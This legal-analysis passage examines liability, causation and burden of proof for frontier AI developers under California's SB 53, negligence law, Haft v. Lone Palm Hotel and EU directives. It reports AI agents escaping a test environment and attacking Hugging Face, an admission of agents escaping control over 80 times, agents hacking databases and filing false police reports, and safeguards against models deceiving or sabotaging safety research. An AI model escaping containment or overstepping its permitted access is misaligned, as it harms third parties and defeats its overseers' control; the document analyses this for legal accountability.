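The criminal might also have turned to another company's model. If there was a 30 percent chance that he would have done the same damage that way, the 75 percent for a missing filter falls to about 53 percent, which is still just enough. The 57 percent for a skipped test falls to 40 percent, which is too low. This defense probably gets stronger with time after a release, because a criminal blocked in the first week may have no substitute but may have several a year later. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief global affairs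 officer, Chris Lehane, regards open-source models as only months behind the leading ones.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework requires safeguards meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke the law.

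OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

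The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, since an earlier, less advanced model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear. Timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply, because a company that can resolve an ambiguity in the document accompanying a release can always resolve it in its own favor. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand.

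The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. The office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an ongoing investigation. The office's November lawsuit centers on an attack on Hugging Face by experimental models.

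If GPT-5.3-Codex had hurt someone, the claim would have depended first on how it caused the harm. The disputed safeguards address a model that deceives the people in charge of it. If a criminal had asked it to attack a hospital and it had obeyed, those safeguards might have done nothing to prevent the harm. They would have been directly relevant if a programmer had asked it to fix some code and it had secretly broken into a hospital's computers to get a password it needed.

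In the second case, whether the patients won could have depended on how the framework was interpreted. If high cybersecurity risk was enough to require the safeguards, the patients had to show only that the safeguards would probably have worked. If the safeguards were required only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the patients would also have had to show that a better test would have found it. Using the figures from the table, this lowers their chance from 75 percent to 57 or 43 percent. They would also have needed to explain why OpenAI had a duty to run a better test, since it had run the tests it considered adequate.

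### Negligence without a broken promise

An injured person can bring a negligence claim without winning that argument about the framework's wording. Ramakrishnan argues that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. It covers careless internal use of a model, poor protection of its weights, and careless release of a dangerous model that works as designed. Product liability law, which makes companies pay for defective products, may not cover a model that the company never sold. That limit could matter for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

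Negligence law also takes account of a model's benefits. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal attack it. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would lead developers to withhold such models, because they would pay for the harm without capturing most of the benefit. Under negligence, leaving out a safeguard isn't automatically careless. A jury may decide that a reasonable developer would have left it out because it blocked too much useful work.

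Skipping an evaluation can be careless even if the developer never promised one in a framework. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses the system to develop a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, which does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing tort law.

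In their example, the criminal could not have developed or used the worm without access to the system, or if the system had had effective safeguards. That is the hardest fact to prove, and a real victim would need evidence of the criminal's skill, the alternatives available and how effective the missing safeguard would have been. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that causation may be difficult to prove in AI cases. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other companies may also have modified the model or built the product the criminal used to access it.

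Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behavior concerns only breach, so it does not solve this problem. AB 316, a California law that Ramakrishnan cites, helps plaintiffs by preventing defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. A developer can still argue that the missing safeguard would have made no difference.

When someone misuses a model, the developer may argue that the criminal should be held responsible instead. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Frontier developers will find it hard to deny that they foresaw cyberattacks and weapons, because they have publicly warned about both. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability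 would harm society. States have disagreed about guns and may also disagree about AI, so whether a developer owes damages for an attack could depend on the state.

In ordinary negligence, the patient can argue that a careful developer would have installed the filter on a model of this kind without waiting for a test. The patient can then base the claim on the missing filter, with its 75 percent figure, rather than on the skipped test. A claim based on the framework may not allow this. The argument works best when the danger was obvious, for example because the developer's previous model had already shown it.

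The attack on Hugging Face involves both kinds of complaint. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote in a multistate letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated, and that the agent escaped through a software vulnerability. Someone suing over the missing check would have to show that it would have found the vulnerability. If nobody knew about the vulnerability before the agent exploited it, an ordinary check might have missed it.

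The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately runs experiments without the protections it puts in its public models. OpenAI could reply that it cannot measure how well a model hacks while a filter stops it from hacking. That would be a reasonable answer about the filters, but it would make it more important to isolate the test and have people watch it. Given the warning signs in the weeks before the attack, a claim that somebody should have switched the agents off is probably the easiest to connect to the harm.

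Evidence of what other developers do can help either the plaintiff or the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators including METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer that did the same could argue that it was as careful as its competitors. A jury may still find the whole industry careless, but it will probably want an expert to describe a better method that was practical at the time.

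Even a successful claim may not bring full compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable, and that a company cannot pay more than it has. Claimants therefore face the greatest risk of not collecting after the kinds of disasters that the frontier AI acts were written to address.

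### Whether strict promises backfire

OpenAI's framework was specific enough for the Midas Project to compare it with what the company did. If breaking a firm promise can lead to damages as well as penalties, developers have even more reason to make their promises vague.

A company that makes no clear promise to run a test still owes ordinary care, so its vagueness mainly makes a breach harder for victims to prove. Suppose Companies A and B each skip a test that would have prevented a $10 million injury, but only Company A had clearly promised to run it. Victims have a 95 percent chance of proving a breach against Company A and a 60 percent chance against Company B. If causation and the amount are certain, expected damages are $9.5 million for Company A and $6 million for Company B.

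But a firm promise may also make a company more likely to run the test. If Company A skips it on 5 percent of such releases and Company B on 20 percent, Company A's expected damages are $475,000 per release and Company B's are $1.2 million. Company A's expected damages stay lower as long as it skips the test on fewer than about 13 percent of releases. The objection therefore applies mainly to a company that expects to break its promises often, and few people would want that company to have an easy way to avoid liability. The objection is more persuasive for a careful company whose promise turns out to be badly drafted, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

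Even with clearer drafting, a developer that finds a danger and ignores it would be easier to sue than one that never looked, as the difference between 75 and 43 percent in the table illustrates. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which is especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover them. A jury can treat a refusal to look as careless, but this only partly removes the temptation not to look, because the victim of an untested model still has to prove what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate the risks properly before anyone is hurt.

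### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no known damages suit rested on a breach of SB 53, and the New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen lawsuits over foundation models, at least eleven of which began before SB 53 took effect. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one of the dozen, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle it and four related cases. Ramakrishnan treats the ruling as early evidence that people harmed by a model in a shocking way can find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury without a frontier AI statute.

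The state of Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, on claims that do not depend on California's statute. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and violations of Florida's consumer protection law. The state seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of putting speed to market ahead of safety, ignoring experts' warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

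Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November rely on California's unfair competition law, so they could depend partly on breaches of SB 53, but neither seeks damages for an injured person. In one, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The complaint describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

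The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They claim they were harmed because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with these dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They presumably mention this to show the loss of money or property that the law requires. Because they want to prevent future harm, they don't have to connect a particular skipped test to a past injury, but they are asking for far more than a court would need to order to enforce a single safety promise.

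The California Attorney General brought the other case, which seeks penalties and court orders. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Hugging Face and others may already have paid for such protection, but they would have to sue separately to recover the money.

They would also need evidence from inside the company. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Records of those incidents could show which warnings its monitors caught, how quickly its staff responded and whether switching the agents off worked. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

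## Who must prove causation when the record is missing

A court can order OpenAI to produce more than blog posts and redacted messages, but if nobody ran a test, there are no results to produce. Someone who sues over the skipped test must then prove what it would have found, so the developer benefits from missing evidence that its own breach caused. Courts usually accept this result because claimants have the burden of proof. Sometimes they shift the burden to the defendant, as in the leading Californian case, which concerned a motel swimming pool.

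### Two drownings that nobody saw

Morris and Ethel Haft arrived at the Lone Palm Hotel in Palm Springs on June 26, 1961, with their five-year-old son, Mark. The next morning, Ethel went shopping while Morris and Mark went to the pool. Another guest saw them playing on two rubber rafts. More than half an hour later, he saw both bodies under the water at the deep end. Nobody had seen them drown, and witnesses disagreed about whether they could swim.

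California law required the Lone Palm Hotel's pool to have a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none. The motel had neither, and the pool area also lacked depth markings, rescue poles and emergency telephone numbers. Ethel Haft and her daughter sued, but a jury found for the motel. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that verdict and ordered a new trial in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970).

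The motel argued that it could have obeyed the law by putting up a sign, so the only question was whether a sign would have saved the Hafts. It said a sign would have made no difference, since two people alone at a pool can see that there is no lifeguard. Justice Tobriner replied that a sign also reminds weak swimmers of the danger. But he recognized that a victim's family would find it "quite difficult" to prove that a sign would have made someone more careful, and he expected every motel without a sign to make the same argument. He therefore read the statute as primarily requiring a lifeguard and excusing some pools from that duty if they posted a sign. A motel that had provided neither was responsible for the lack of a lifeguard.

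The family still had to connect the lack of a lifeguard to the deaths. The court thought a lifeguard would very probably have saved the Hafts, because the pool was small and there were only two people to watch. It could not be sure, because nobody knew how the accident had happened. That was partly the motel's fault, since a lifeguard's main job is to rescue people but a lifeguard is also a witness. The court therefore required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. If the motel could not, it would lose on causation, although it could still argue that Morris Haft's own carelessness barred the claim over his death.

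The court relied on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third and nobody could tell whose pellet hit him. Each hunter had to prove that the pellet was not his. Tobriner thought the case against the motel was stronger in one respect, because the hunters could not have foreseen that firing at the same moment would hide which of them was responsible, but a motel can foresee that without a lifeguard there may be no witness to a drowning.

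Under *Haft*, breaking a safety rule shifts the burden only if the defendant's negligence made it practically impossible for the plaintiff to prove causation and there is a "substantial probability" that the negligence was a cause of the accident. The rule is not limited to pools. Headnotes on Recreation Law restate it in a case about a marathon whose organizer admitted that it had not given the runners enough of what it had promised.

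### Monitors, tests and reports

The closest AI equivalent of a lifeguard is a monitor that watches a model while it works. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will supervise its AI agents and log their actions, but the developer leaves the agents unsupervised for a weekend. The agents break into a hospital's network, and patients are hurt. Supervisors might have stopped the agents, and their log would have shown when the attack started and whether anyone had time to react. The patients have a good argument for shifting the burden of proving causation to the developer if the attack lasted two days, but if it was over in ten seconds, they likely can't show a substantial probability that a supervisor would have prevented it.

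A skipped evaluation also leaves a foreseeable gap in the evidence. However, experts can still run the missing test on a saved copy of the model, whereas nobody can repeat a drowning. As long as that copy exists, the claimant cannot easily argue that the developer has made proof impossible. The argument is much stronger if the developer has deleted the model, or has changed it so much that a new test would reveal little about the version that did the harm.

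Moving the burden also has a limited effect, because it changes the result only when the evidence is too poor to support a figure. In the earlier example of a criminal's attack on a hospital, the skipped test had a 60 percent chance of detecting the danger, and there was a 43 percent chance that compliance would have prevented the patient's injury. That patient loses wherever the burden lies, because the developer can use the same figures to show a 57 percent chance that the injury would have happened anyway. But if experts can say only that the test had between a 20 and a 90 percent chance of detecting the danger, the chance that it would have prevented the injury is between 14 and 64 percent. A jury that cannot narrow that range has to decide against whoever has the burden.

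An unpublished report is more like the missing sign in *Haft* than the missing lifeguard. The court avoided deciding whether the Hafts would have obeyed a sign by holding the motel responsible for the missing lifeguard. It could do so because the statute let motels post a sign instead of providing a lifeguard. SB 53 doesn't give developers a similar choice, because a developer must follow its framework whether or not it publishes a transparency report.

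The user who broke a wrist before a late transparency report appeared could cite *Haft* to argue that the developer should have held back the model, since the court did not let the motel choose the cheaper way of complying after the fact. But *Haft* depended on a statute whose main requirement was a lifeguard, and SB 53 is not mainly meant to keep models off the market. The delay also didn't destroy any evidence, because the report exists and anyone who might have acted on it can testify.

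The California Supreme Court has also refused to infer causation from the absence of a precaution. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three people who were never identified attacked a delivery worker at a large apartment complex. She argued that the owners should have provided more security. The court held that she had not shown that more guards or working gates would have prevented the attack. The attackers might have been tenants entitled to be there, and crimes happen even where security is excellent. A developer could similarly argue that a criminal might have got past any filter.

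### Whether courts assume that people heed warnings

Some states address missing warnings through a *heeding presumption*. Once a user shows that a product lacked an adequate warning, the court presumes that the user would have followed one, unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. One reason, according to the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *The Role Of The Heeding Presumption In Failure To Warn Litigation*, is that courts in many places bar injured people from testifying about what they would have done with a warning, because they regard such testimony as self-serving and speculative. Without a presumption, injured people might have no evidence on this point.

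Many states had adopted the rule by the time of Bohmholdt's *The Heeding Presumption and Its Application* (2003). The California Court of Appeal's *Corbo v. Taylor-Dunn Mfg. Co* (2014), an unpublished opinion about an electric truck that crushed a worker's foot, describes New Jersey's version, under which a manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the user would not have heeded a warning, for example because the user had ignored similar ones.

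The presumption comes from a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* that lets a seller who gives an adequate warning assume that people will read and follow it. Courts that favor the presumption apply the same assumption in favor of injured users when there was no warning. Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* notes that California has not adopted the presumption.

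The main California authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Co* (2010). In November 2005, two plumbers were trying to light a water heater at a school construction site. Natural gas has no smell of its own, so gas companies add one, but the school's new steel pipes had absorbed it. The plumbers let gas out of a pipe in a closet, smelled nothing, and lit the heater. The explosion burned them both. A jury awarded each of them more than $1 million, plus $5 million in punitive damages, because the gas company had not warned anyone that the smell could fade.

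The appeals court overturned the whole award. It agreed that the plumbers would have acted differently if they had known about the danger, but wrote that their arguments "confuse knowledge with causation". They also had to prove that a warning would have reached them. There was no evidence that they visited the gas company's website, read its bills or studied a trade publication. The water heater's manual warned that the smell could fade, but neither had read it.

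This is a serious obstacle to a claim over an unpublished transparency report, because the report would also have been a warning on a website. *Huitt* suggests that adopting the heeding presumption might not remove it. The court noted that a Missouri court had applied the presumption without considering whether the warning would have reached the user. A hospital that requires its staff to read every transparency report before buying a model can use that rule to show that the report would have reached them, but an ordinary user usually has no such evidence. The law is also unclear when someone other than the injured person would have been the reader. In *Himes*, the California Supreme Court left open whether a patient's claim fails if the doctor would never have read a stronger warning.

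California would have reason to be cautious about adopting the presumption for these reports. It makes sense for a label on a table saw because most users will at least see the label. But hardly any shoppers open a software license, and presuming that ordinary users would have read a long technical report would probably be wrong nearly every time.

### What courts infer from missing records

A court can also leave the burden with the claimant but hold the missing record against the defendant. Section 413 of California's Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when they decide what to infer against that party. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if the party deleted them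 to keep them from its opponent, not if it lost them through carelessness. Neither rule fits a developer that never ran a test, because it had no record to suppress or delete.

The English Court of Appeal held in 2010 that when a defendant should have created a record and did not, the judge should treat the claimant's evidence "benevolently", as Keoghs' *Lost in Time* (2019) recounts. The claimant, Thomas Keefe, had been a ship's cook for more than 35 years and blamed his partial hearing loss on noise aboard the Isle of Man Steam Packet's ferries. The company had not measured the noise as it should have. Keefe had died by the time of the ruling, and Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reported that his widow received £3,180.

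That approach could help someone injured after a developer skipped an evaluation it should have run. If the claimant's expert thinks the evaluation would have revealed the danger and the developer's expert disagrees, the judge can resolve the doubt against the developer. The claimant must still produce some evidence.

In the later case of *Mackenzie v Alcoa*, better evidence was available, and the employer won even though it could not produce any noise surveys. Mackenzie worked in an Alcoa factory from 1963 to 1976 and also lost hearing. According to the law firm DWF (2019), an engineer used measurements from similar workplaces to estimate that the noise had probably stayed below 90 decibels. The trial judge preferred this estimate to Mackenzie's recollection that he had to shout or use hand signals. According to Cedrec's *Appeal against decision for noise-induced hearing loss allowed* (2020),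 the judge also accepted that Alcoa might have carried out surveys and lost them. A High Court judge reversed the decision, but the Court of Appeal ruled for Alcoa in 2019.

An AI developer could similarly rely on tests that others ran on the same model or a closely related one. How much a court infers from a missing record also depends on why it is missing. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) quotes the factors from a 2025 Court of Appeal decision, which include how closely the breach relates to the missing evidence and what other evidence the parties could have produced. A skipped cybersecurity test, unlike a missing contact address, relates closely to whether a model could hack a hospital.

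California's SB 53 does little to preserve records. Under section 22757.12(f), a developer may redact trade secrets and certain sensitive information from its published documents, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement covers a test score blacked out in a transparency report, but not the raw logs behind the score if they were never part of the report. It also doesn't apply to a developer that leaves the score out altogether or publishes nothing.

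The five-year retention period may also be too short. If a developer redacts a filter's failure rate in January 2027, it may be free to delete the figure in January 2032. Someone the model injures in December 2031 normally has two years to sue in California and might not hire a lawyer until the figure is gone. A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but the developer may not yet know about the injury. Deleting the figure early would violate the act, but the main penalty clause doesn't cover that violation. The strongest deterrent may therefore be the risk that a jury will infer that the missing figure would have hurt the developer's case.

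### Europe's two approaches

The European Union has gone further than California in helping claimants with missing evidence, although it abandoned the more relevant of two proposals. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have required national courts to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system produced, or failed to produce, if three conditions were met:

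- The defendant had breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It was "reasonably likely, based on the circumstances of the case", that the fault had influenced the system's output.
- The claimant had shown that the output, or the lack of one, "gave rise to the damage".

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For high-risk systems, which the EU's AI Act regulates most heavily, the claimant would have had to prove a breach of a duty in one of five areas: the quality of training data, transparency toward the people who operate the system, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of faults. For other systems, including most chatbots, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

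The Commission's recitals distinguish filing duties from safety duties, much as Judge Lehman distinguished Shyne's missing license from his treatment of Clara Brown. The presumption would not apply if a company failed to file required documents with the authorities and its system then physically injured someone, because the Commission reasoned that a failure to file or register "could not be considered as reasonably likely to have influenced the output". But a court could apply the presumption if a company failed to keep a system within its approved area of operation and the system hurt someone outside that area.

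The Commission included some informational duties in the list. Poor instructions can lead an operator to misuse a system, whereas a form held by a government office does not affect how the system runs. But the proposal did not cover harm that a person caused by acting on an AI system's advice, so it would not have helped the user who followed a chatbot's instructions for repairing a shelf.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

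The other proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The claimant doesn't need to prove fault but must ordinarily prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 lets courts presume defectiveness, causation, or both in the following cases, and the defendant can rebut every presumption.

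| What the court presumes | Condition | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence pursuant to Article 9(1)", which applies once a claim is plausible | A developer withholds its test results |
| Defect | The product violates "mandatory product safety requirements laid down in Union or national law" and "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered by the injured person" | A high-risk system lacks the required human oversight |
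| Defect | The damage came from "an obvious malfunction of the product during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances" | A delivery robot drives into a pedestrian on an empty sidewalk |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question" | An intruder uses a security flaw in a medical system to change a patient's dose |
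| Defect, causal link or both | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that the defect or link is likely | The claimant would have to explain a model's inner workings |

Several of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could satisfy the second condition once they apply to the system. The best candidates are the requirements for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The duty to build systems that keep logs may be the most useful when a record is missing. According to the directive's recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product cannot log information about its operation as the law requires. This is close to the reasoning in *Haft*, since a company cannot benefit from the absence of a record that its product should have been able to keep.

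A duty to register a system in a database is much less likely to qualify as a product safety requirement, because registration does not make the system safer. Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is harder to classify. It requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A claimant could argue that the duties to reduce risks and secure the model are product safety requirements, and a developer could reply that they regulate the company rather than the product. Either way, a late incident report would be a poor basis for the presumption, because reporting an incident does not alter the product.

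The directive also changes what the claimant has to prove. The claimant must show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so what a skipped test would have found may not matter. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability. But the directive compensates only natural persons, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for professional purposes. So Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July attack.

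### The case against moving the burden

Justice Roger Traynor, quoted in *Haft*, defended the rule about the two hunters by saying it was better to hold a negligent person liable for an injury he did not cause than to leave an innocent victim with nothing. At least one of the hunters had certainly caused the injury, whereas a failure to publish a report may well have caused none. Shifting the burden of proof could therefore make a developer pay for injuries it could not have prevented by publishing.

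In the earlier example, a flaw injures 1,000 people, and a published report would have spared 60 of them. Suppose nobody can prove this figure or identify the 60. Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing, and 60 people go without compensation they deserve. If the developer has the burden of proof and cannot meet it, it pays all 1,000, including 940 who would have been hurt anyway. At an average of $50,000 each, it would pay $50 million for a failure that caused $3 million in harm. Developers might respond by publishing every conceivable warning, which would make the important ones harder to find.

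Shifting the burden is easier to justify when the missing monitor would probably have worked. If it would have saved 800 of the 1,000, shifting the burden overcompensates 200 people, while leaving it with the claimants could deny compensation to 800. Courts should therefore keep the "substantial probability" condition in *Haft* when they apply the case to AI.

Companies have also objected to the uncertainty, and they opposed reversing the burden of proof when the European Commission consulted them. The Commission instead chose presumptions that defendants could rebut. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive likewise express the aim of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". A claimant in a technically complex case must still show that a defect or causal link is at least likely.

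Opponents can add that the state can already seek civil penalties, so courts don't need to relax the rules on causation to make developers take their duties seriously. This is a good argument against awarding damages for a late report, but it is weaker where the missing record would have supported a claim larger than the penalty. A developer that expects a test to produce the evidence for a $10 million claim would save money by skipping the test, even if it then had to pay California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

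Developers know far more about their models than the people their models injure, and some argue that the burden of proof should therefore shift to developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that this imbalance systematically disadvantages claimants. California courts have sometimes given weight to access to evidence, as when the state's Supreme Court required a defendant who blamed an accident on brake failure to prove what had been wrong with the brakes. But better access is a reason only to make a developer hand over the evidence it has. It does not help the developer prove how a stranger would have reacted to a report, which the developer may know no better than the claimant does.

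Legislators could make the dispute less important by requiring developers to keep their test results, monitoring logs and a secure copy of each released model for ten years, the period after which most claims under the European directive expire. Experts could then run a skipped test on the stored model, and a developer that had deleted the model would find it much harder to argue that the claimant should bear the consequences.
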